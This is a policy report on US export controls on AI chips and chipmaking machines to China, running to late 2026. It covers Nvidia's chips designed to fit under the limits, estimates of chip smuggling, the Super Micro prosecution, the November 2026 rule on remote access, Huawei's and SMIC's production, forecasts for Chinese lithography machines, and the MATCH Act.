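1. **Design.** Engineers work out the chip's circuits. In the early 2020s Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.
2. **Fabrication.** A factory prints the circuits on silicon. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.
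3. **Memory.** A fast processor is wasted if data reaches it slowly, so AI chips use stacks of special high-bandwidth memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of it.
4. **Packaging.** A factory mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side and joins them with very fine wiring. TSMC does most of this for Nvidia.
5. **Data centre.** Companies such as Super Micro and Dell build the chips into servers, often eight at a time. Cloud companies install the servers by the thousand and rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this business outside China.

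The AI chip supply chain is narrowest at fabrication, where one company depends on another's machines. It widens again once the chips are in servers, because distributors, brokers and small cloud companies can all buy them, and most of the known leaks happened at that stage.

### Why compute looked easy to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gave four reasons why governments could control compute more easily than data, algorithms or skilled people.

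Compute is detectable because large AI data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses more than 25 megawatts, and its owner has to get permits and a large power connection. Compute is also excludable, meaning that people can be prevented from using it, which is not true of a published file. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up their speed, while nobody can measure a researcher's talent that way. Its supply is also concentrated in a few companies.

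Sastry and colleagues knew that these properties had limits. A company could put a data centre underground or inside a factory, and a satellite photograph doesn't show what the computers inside a building are doing. The argument about excludability also has a gap. The holder of a chip can stop others from using it, but once Nvidia has sold the chip, the holder is the customer, not the American government.

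### Chips built to fit under the limits

Quantifiability ran into trouble first. To rate a chip, American officials multiply the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. They now call the result total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is:

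1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both a processing performance rating of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the processors fast and slowed the connections. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its older A100 chip with 400-gigabyte connections. It later slowed the connections on the H100 and called that version the H800. Both were legal to sell and still very good chips, although slower connections are a disadvantage when thousands of chips train a model together.

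A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection limit, which brought both chips under the controls. It also added limits on performance per square millimetre to stop companies from getting around the rule with many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell just below the new limits.

| Chip | Limit | Chip's figure |
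|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 600 gigabytes per second between chips (2022) | 400 |
| H20 | TPP of 2,400 (2023) | About 2,370 |
| H200 | TPP of 21,000 (2026) | About 15,800 |
| AMD's MI325X | TPP of 21,000 (2026) | About 20,900 |

The H20's rating is only about 15 per cent of the H100's, so it is a poor chip for training. But Nvidia gave it faster memory than the H100. A chip running a finished model often spends much of its time waiting for data, so the H20 is better at that job than its rating suggests. GAO had made a similar complaint about MTOPS, the old rating for supercomputers.

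China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States imposed a licence requirement in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It puts their total computing power at about 220,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the same as 220,000 H100s. Washington lifted the restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports itself.

Compute is easy to count, as Sastry and colleagues said, but a rule has to specify what to count, and a chip designer can reduce whatever the rule measures while keeping everything else.

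### The abandoned global rule and the H200

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to extend chip export controls to almost every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing rules. It would also have restricted exports of the trained parameters of some advanced AI models, unless the developers had published them.

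Chip companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not issue one until November 2026. During those eighteen months, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

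The administration also relaxed the limits on direct sales, announcing on 8 December 2025 that it would approve exports of the H200 to China. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues against the decision and calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. The H200 does as many operations per second as an H100 but has more and faster memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the details in January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials would consider applications one by one instead of normally refusing them. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the earlier limits, but officials seem to have chosen the new ones to fit chips already on sale, as they did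 with supercomputers in 2000.

For each chip model, sellers could send China at most half the number they had shipped to American customers, and they had to show that the exports would not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples from every shipment. Buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. The Bureau's default was still to refuse applications from Chinese companies' branches in other countries, so a Chinese company could find it easier to get an H200 in Shanghai than for a branch in Singapore.

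### How many chips smugglers moved

Early smuggling was small. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, described an underground market in Shenzhen. Its best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year.

Smuggling became more attractive after October 2023, when Chinese companies could no longer buy the A800 and H800 legally. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen says that he knows of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before then, but that industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. In mid-2024, journalists at *The Information* interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

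Going by those dates, bypassing the chip control became common within about a year and a half, which is about as long as Russia took to start mass-producing drones with restricted parts. But smuggled chips could cost one and a half to two times the normal price, according to Epoch AI.

By December 2024 sellers were openly advertising controlled chips. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS thought the data were probably unreliable, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

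Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. It estimated the total twice, once from the chips diverted from legitimate sellers and once from the chips that reached buyers in China.

For the first estimate, it collected court cases and news reports from 2024 and 2025 in which chips had allegedly gone missing or been sent to China. These added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations may be false, and most smuggling probably never comes to light. In simplified form, the estimate is:

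S = A × r ÷ d

Here A is the number of chips in the allegations, r is the share of those that really reached China, and d is the share of all smuggling that journalists or prosecutors have discovered. Epoch AI thought d was most likely about 25 per cent but could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. Its median result, about 530,000, is roughly what the formula gives if r is 47 per cent:

282,000 × 0.47 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 530,000

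The total would be about 1.3 million if d were 10 per cent, and about 166,000 if it were 80 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate, and Epoch AI based its guess partly on how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

For its second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for chips that buyers smuggled themselves. For 2024 it used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together.

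Epoch AI ran thousands of random combinations of these guesses and blended the two results. Its median estimate was that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. But the three estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they were. The ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from CNAS.

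The first method also depends heavily on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which make up nearly nine-tenths of the chips in the allegations. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. Megaspeed says it obeys all relevant laws, and Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of the chips unaccounted for went to China.

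Customs figures provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers lying to Malaysian customs could explain the $3.2 billion gap, but countries also record goods in transit differently, so some of it may not come from smuggling.

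Losing track of this many chips counts against the claim that compute is detectable. A government can find a large data centre, but its best estimate of how many chips have leaked may be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Even with this leakage, China's access to compute is far from equal. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, the country had about 2 million at the end of 2025, or roughly 9 per cent of the world total. Broadcom shipped about that much computing power in the AI chips it supplies to Google in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The compute that chip companies add worldwide each quarter is also doubling every nine months, so smugglers would have to keep expanding to maintain their share.

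China would probably have bought far more foreign chips without the controls. Nobody can say how many more, because its companies might have been short of money or electricity instead, and some would have bought Chinese chips anyway.

### The Super Micro case

In the largest prosecution so far, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, over a scheme involving $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to Epoch AI's account of the indictment, the defendants arranged for a front company to order far more servers than it could store or use, and brokers then sent most of them on to China.

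Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, says prosecutors also accuse the defendants of using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. Allen describes other smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to different machines. An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels can easily miss this. Such tricks are one argument for the Chip Security Act and its location checks inside the chips.

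One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, AsiaOne reported in October (*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

The $2.5 billion figure is the value of what the front company bought, and the amount that reached China is less certain. The indictment states that $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest that at least half of the total reached China.

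Prosecutors filed the charges almost a year after those deliveries. By then the servers could have been running for months, and a conviction won't recover them. It may still discourage other executives, because a scheme this large needs people inside legitimate companies who have careers and property in the United States. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes another such arrest, of the owner of a Californian technology company. Epoch AI thinks the recent cases may have reduced smuggling, but there are no figures yet.

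### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries without breaking American law. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how companies such as Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold computing time to Chinese technology companies.

In a January 2009 opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a data centre could therefore legally serve customers in a country to which it was illegal to send the chips.

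Officials knew about the gap, and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reports would at least have shown how much Chinese companies were renting. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without such checks the American government cannot know how China is using compute.

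Public estimates of how much computing power China rents are very rough. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that customers anywhere could rent about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025. This is a very high upper limit on Chinese use, since American companies and everyone else rent from the same supply. China could be renting more or less computing power than it gets from smuggled chips.

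The owner of a rented chip can switch off the customer's access, which from Washington's point of view is a big advantage over smuggling. This makes rented compute excludable in the way Sastry and colleagues described, but only if the government can make the owner act. Until November 2026, American rules gave most foreign data centres no reason to refuse Chinese customers.

### The November 2026 rule

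The Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on remote access in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers likely routes to China. Sales to data centres owned by American companies are exempt, but the exporter has to report them.

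The other change applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. In H100s, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A company training a leading model would need many times that number. It could try to rent a few hundred chips from each of many data centres, but the rule adds together the computing power of sites that work as a single system. Chips at unconnected sites would be much less useful for training. A company that only wants to run a finished model can split the work more easily, since each user's request can go to a different site.

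Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". The threat could be effective because cloud companies have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive. The United States has similar leverage over users of its encrypted GPS signal, who need new keys from it. But the threat is weaker against a company that expects to lose its Nvidia supply anyway.

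The rule has an exception for systems that online retailers and social media companies use, on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat. Some of China's biggest AI developers, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, are also in those businesses. Chips used to recommend videos can often train AI models as well, so the rule's effectiveness depends heavily on how officials check what an exempt system is doing. A Chinese company could also rent computing power through a front company with no visible Chinese owner, and the seller needs a licence only if it knows about the arrangement.

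Enforcement may depend on who wins an argument inside the administration. The Commerce Department normally drafts such rules, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one and told Commerce to publish it. The Treasury secretary said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that Commerce had not. McGuire, a former State Department official, told *The Wall Street Journal* that Commerce had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

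The timing also suggests that the rule could serve as leverage in negotiations. The Bureau released it days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Shenzhen, and AsiaOne notes that Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before such meetings. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to respond.

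### Why chips leak more easily than the machines that make them

Concentrated supply has held up better than the other three properties, but it helps control chipmaking machines much more than it helps control chips. There is no known trade in smuggled EUV machines comparable to the one in AI chips.

The 1995 checklist for supercomputer exports explains most of the difference. An EUV machine is about the size of a bus and costs well over $100 million. ASML delivers a few dozen a year directly to a handful of customers, and its own engineers install and maintain them. ASML would therefore notice if one went missing, and a thief would struggle to keep it running.

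Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year. They pass through server makers and distributors, fit in ordinary freight, and work for years without a visit from the manufacturer. The smuggling cases Epoch AI describes range from a college student with six chips to the Super Micro case, which involved tens of thousands. A smuggler can start small and reinvest the profit, which is impossible with a machine sold only as one enormous, very expensive unit.

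A chip is worth much less to China than a chipmaking machine, which can help make chips for many years. A government can therefore tolerate some chips leaking to China, but even one advanced machine would be a serious loss.

Concentration also creates a political problem, because a company with most of the world market has a lot to lose from export controls and plenty of money to spend on fighting them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months before the United States relaxed its policy on the H200. American software companies had argued against the encryption controls in much the same way, by pointing to lost sales.

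### Chips waiting in Hong Kong

The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China under licence in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to send more (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

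Kress did not give a reason, but the most likely one is the Chinese government's own restrictions. Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and has refused to approve large-scale imports of the H200. Several big internet companies have received only about 10,000 of the chips each. Reuters reported that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

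The figure of 600,000 chips may be too high. At $25,000 each, they would cost $15 billion, about six times what Nvidia sold to China in the quarter, so most of them would have to come from earlier sales or other sellers. If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

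US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips have already passed American export controls. Chinese companies need more compute, but their government is holding the chips back because it wants companies to buy Chinese ones.

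## China's own chips and chipmaking machines, 2019 to 2026

If Beijing turns away the H200, Chinese companies need other chips to use. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, now makes most of them. SMIC prints its advanced chips with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. In 2019 the United States persuaded the Netherlands to block the sale of ASML's most advanced type of machine to China, and none is known to have reached China since.

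### How a lithography machine works

A lithography machine projects a pattern from a plate, called a mask, onto a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. The factory etches that pattern into the disc, or wafer, and repeats the process for the next layer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ NA

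NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm). They are called immersion machines because they have a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines mostly have an NA of only 0.33, but their wavelength is 13.5 nm:

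Immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 43 nm

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 12 nm

Chipmakers label each generation of chips with a number, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The number no longer measures anything on the chip, but a 7 nm chip does have lines much narrower than 43 nm.

A DUV machine can still print lines that are too close together for a single exposure by multipatterning. The factory prints half of the lines, then prints the other half in the gaps between them. A layer that needs four exposures takes four times as much machine time, and every exposure has to line up with the last to within a few nanometres. Each extra step can also ruin some chips, so a factory without EUV gets fewer good chips from each wafer and pays more for each one. As a made-up example, if each extra step ruined 1 per cent of the chips, 30 extra steps would leave 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, in working order.

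TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018, so the 2019 block on EUV did not stop China from reaching 7 nm, but it made going further much harder.

### Why nobody has copied the machines

Lithography machines are hard to smuggle because they are huge and ASML knows where they are, and they are even harder to copy. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the American forecasting group AI Futures Project and a publication called The Substrate, says that an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. The machine makes EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Ordinary lenses absorb this light, so the machine needs extraordinarily smooth mirrors, which a subsidiary of the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML.

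Iran was offering a copy of a German drone engine for sale about five years after it began smuggling the originals. An engineer can take a small piston engine apart and measure it, but measuring an EUV machine's mirror doesn't show how Zeiss polished it. People who spent years fixing earlier EUV machines also hold much of the knowledge needed to keep one running. The Japanese companies Canon and Nikon already made lithography machines, but neither managed to sell an EUV one.

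However, the Chinese government's EUV project has bought second-hand components through intermediaries and hired former ASML employees. People involved said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without them. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them.

### Huawei's chips

In September 2020, American rules stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips. In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that SMIC made China's 7 nm chips on ASML DUV machines that the country had stockpiled before the restrictions. SMIC still depended on foreign machines, though older ones, even as many people took the phone as proof that the controls had failed. SMIC has since introduced a somewhat more advanced process, which Huawei uses in its Kirin 9030 phone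 chip. But it has apparently not produced 5 nm chips with an acceptable share of them working, while TSMC now makes 2 nm chips.

Huawei's AI chips are called Ascend. The main one in 2025, the 910C, joins two dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. Huawei announced the 910C's successors in September 2025. The table compares the chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in the American export rules. The figures for the newer two are based on speeds Huawei announced.

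| Chip | Date | TPP | Compared with an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | About 12,800 | 81% |
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | About 8,000 | 51% |
| Ascend 960 | Late 2027 | About 16,000 | 101% |

The 960 would therefore match the H100 about five years after the H100's release. The 950 has a lower rating than the chip it follows, though it more efficiently handles some of the short number formats that AI developers now use. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 910Cs and can do more calculations per second than Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same period, but uses about four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the bigger problem is making enough chips.

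### How many chips Huawei can make

Some of Huawei's AI chips contain dies made by TSMC rather than by a Chinese manufacturer. A research firm found one in 2024 when it opened an Ascend processor. TSMC had been making a matching design for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. Estimates of how many dies Huawei obtained through such intermediaries range from about 2 million to 2.9 million. The higher figure would be enough for more than 1.4 million 910Cs, so Huawei's sales in 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what SMIC can produce.

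Memory also limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. A 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the United States banned sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Huawei had already stockpiled millions of stacks, mostly from Samsung. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 910Cs, even if SMIC could make dies for more. Huawei says it has developed its own memory for the 950 but has not said how much it can make.

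The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours chip controls, estimated that Huawei's 2026 output, measured in computing power, would be at most a few per cent of American companies' output. McGuire, the former State Department official, put it at 4 per cent of Nvidia's output alone, falling to 2 per cent in 2027. He assumed that Huawei would make many more chips each year, but its share would still fall because Nvidia's chips were improving faster.

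Other estimates are more optimistic about China. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. With two dies in each 910C, that would be:

1,600,000 ÷ 2 × 0.81 ≈ 650,000 H100-equivalents

This is about as much computing power as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, so it would matter a great deal to Chinese developers. But it is only about a third of what Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026. Estimates of how many chips Huawei will make vary widely, and those for 2025 alone ranged from 200,000, according to an American official, to about 800,000, according to SemiAnalysis. Even the high estimates leave Huawei far behind. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was seeking permission to sell in China, has said that the country is "nanoseconds behind". That may be fair for chip design, but it is hard to reconcile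 with these production figures.

### Forecasting the first Chinese machines

SMIC could make many more AI chips if it had more immersion DUV machines. ASML has about 98.7 per cent of the market for these machines, so it matters a lot when China can build good ones itself.

In June 2026 AI Futures Project forecast two milestones. One was large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips on Chinese DUV machines, and the other was the same for 5 nm chips on Chinese EUV machines. It used ASML's history as a guide and worked out each date in the same way:

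forecast year = year China reached a stage + years ASML's technology took from that stage

It applied this once to the whole industry and once to the best machine China was reported to have.

| Milestone | Starting point | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with DUV | Start of the industry | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| 7 nm with DUV | Best Chinese machine | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
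| 5 nm with EUV | Start of the industry | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Best Chinese machine | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

A month later the forecast seemed badly wrong. A little-known state company, Shanghai Aishengna, had started producing immersion DUV machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML's shares fell 8 per cent after the first report.

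But the forecast was about commercial 7 nm chips, and when it was made, SMIC was already known to be testing a Chinese immersion machine whose makers hoped for mass production in 2027. The July news put production slightly ahead of that schedule but gave no indication of whether the machines could print 7 nm chips in bulk.

ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion machines a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, so five machines is about 4 per cent of its annual volume and 20 is about 15 per cent. Chinese factories already have an estimated 343 ASML immersion machines. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need about 17 years to replace them, even if its machines were as fast as ASML's.

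Aishengna's lithography machines almost certainly don't match ASML's best. The *Financial Times* compared an earlier version with an ASML model from 2008. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour and align exposures to within 2.5 nm, but Aishengna has published no figures for either measure. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that the company had delivered its first five machines, while The Straits Times still expected deliveries later in the year. Both described the machines as going to chipmakers for testing. Many of the critical parts come from Japan, and late deliveries of parts have limited output to about five machines in 2026. A new export control could stop those deliveries altogether.

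After the July news, the Swiss bank UBS forecast high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years and said EUV machines were unlikely within ten, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS thinks China is further behind than the AI Futures Project does, even though its forecast sounds much faster. It compares China's abilities with ASML's in about 2004, while the AI Futures Project chose 2007. Both forecasts can be right, because ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004 but TSMC did not use the technology for commercial 7 nm chips until 2018.

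AI Futures Project's method relies on the history of only one company, and its earliest DUV date in the second row is based on the year ASML shipped a suitable machine, three years before the first commercial chips. China could also move faster than ASML did because it knows which approaches worked. For example, a Chinese team can skip liquid xenon, which ASML tried in its EUV light source before switching to tin. AI could help too, mainly with software and simulation, though engineers would still have to test real machines on wafers. But Chinese suppliers are less experienced than ASML's were, and one bad component can delay a whole machine.

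The mid-2030s still seem a reasonable central guess for commercial 7 nm production on Chinese machines, with a fair chance of the early 2030s. News that SMIC had moved a large share of its advanced production onto Chinese machines would be a good reason to move this estimate earlier, and much stronger evidence than another announcement of a new machine.

### The EUV prototype

China's EUV project finished a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. Reuters revealed it that December. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it has not printed a chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

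Its light source is probably one of the weak points. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. With less light, each exposure takes longer, so a factory would make fewer chips a day. Another team's source converts 3.42 per cent of its laser energy into EUV light and would need about 5.5 per cent to be commercially useful.

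A first chip made with a Chinese EUV machine in 2028 or 2030 would be a major achievement, but it would still be consistent with a forecast of commercial production in 2037. ASML shipped its first demonstration EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not use EUV commercially until 2019.

### Whether the controls backfired

Huang and other critics argue that export controls gave China the motive to build its own industry. Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to risk their production on Chinese machines. SMEE, a state-backed company that has worked on lithography since 2002, began selling a simple DUV machine in the early 2010s and dropped it because hardly anyone was interested. A Chinese executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine".

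Chinese chip factories bought 35 per cent of their equipment from Chinese companies in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. The memory maker YMTC once got about half its equipment from American suppliers and is now moving to factories with mostly Chinese machines. The critics' best example is Huawei, which had been a satisfied customer of TSMC. After losing that supply, it became "a central organiser" of the Chinese equipment industry, according to Li (2026) in *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*.

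Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted to make its own chips and chipmaking machines anyway. The government was funding lithography in 2002, and its "Made in China 2025" plan made EUV a goal in 2015, four years before the Dutch block. They also say the controls have slowed China down. SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018. If it had arrived, SMIC could have started learning to use EUV at about the same time as TSMC.

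The growth in Chinese equipment doesn't settle the argument, because several things changed at once. Subsidies rose, and since the end of 2025 the government has required new factory capacity to get at least half its equipment from Chinese suppliers. In 2025 Chinese companies supplied only 18 per cent of lithography equipment, the most tightly controlled type, and mostly for older chips and packaging. They supplied over 40 per cent of etching machines, which cut the printed pattern into the wafer. The difference could mean that the controls on lithography worked best, or that lithography machines are the hardest to build.

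Chinese buyers' behaviour when they have a choice would be better evidence. If they went back to foreign machines as soon as a control was lifted, the control would have been their main reason for buying Chinese ones. They still choose ASML when they can, and ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China. But when the US government lifted its restriction on the H200, the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. Relaxing controls now evidently does not end China's push for self-sufficiency, although its government might have been less determined if the controls had never existed.

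Both sides are probably right. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers they had been unable to win, but also kept SMIC from buying the machines it needed to keep up with TSMC. The second effect looks much larger so far, since no Chinese lithography machine is known to be making advanced chips commercially. That could change in the late 2030s if Chinese companies are selling cheap lithography machines to the rest of the world.

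### The MATCH Act

American rules stop American companies from selling or servicing some equipment that Dutch and Japanese companies can still supply. In April 2026, Senator Pete Ricketts and Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill meant to end this difference.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to list "chokepoint" equipment, which a summary from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) describes as machines that adversaries cannot produce themselves, and nobody could sell the listed equipment anywhere in China. The list would have to include immersion DUV machines, according to the Office of Representative Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. If Aishengna's machines work well, immersion DUV machines will no longer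 fit the description in the senator's summary, and American exporters could make the foreign availability argument they once made about supercomputers.

The bill also covers every factory that SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC run. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that, the United States would apply its own licensing rules to allied companies' machines.

The Dutch government is angry about the US bill to curb ASML's sales to China. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). JP Morgan estimates that the bill would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). The Netherlands has leverage because Washington needs its cooperation to keep EUV machines out of China.

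Congressional leaders plan to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress had not voted on the final text by 5 December. The Dutch prime minister plans to raise the MATCH Act with President Trump at a summit in Miami in mid-December.

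### Servicing the machines China already has

A ban on new machines would not affect the machines already in China. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy CTS that China has 343 immersion machines. SMIC uses these to make its advanced chips, including Huawei's AI chips. The machines need spare parts, software updates and skilled repairs for as long as they run, so ASML still has some control over them years after the sale.

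A ban on servicing the chipmaking machines China already has may be the strongest measure left to the United States and its allies. It would affect chip production this year, while a ban on new machines mostly limits future growth. It is also harder to get around than a ban on selling chips, because a Chinese company can hide H200s in a warehouse but can't stockpile years of visits from ASML's engineers.

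Chinese factories have been preparing for the loss of ASML's support by hiring independent engineers and buying grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running. YMTC stayed in business after American toolmakers withdrew their staff from its factory in October 2022, and it replaced much of their equipment. Lithography machines would be harder to replace, and there is no good public estimate of how quickly they would deteriorate without ASML. The factories could lose output within months, or manage for years with more breakdowns and fewer good chips.

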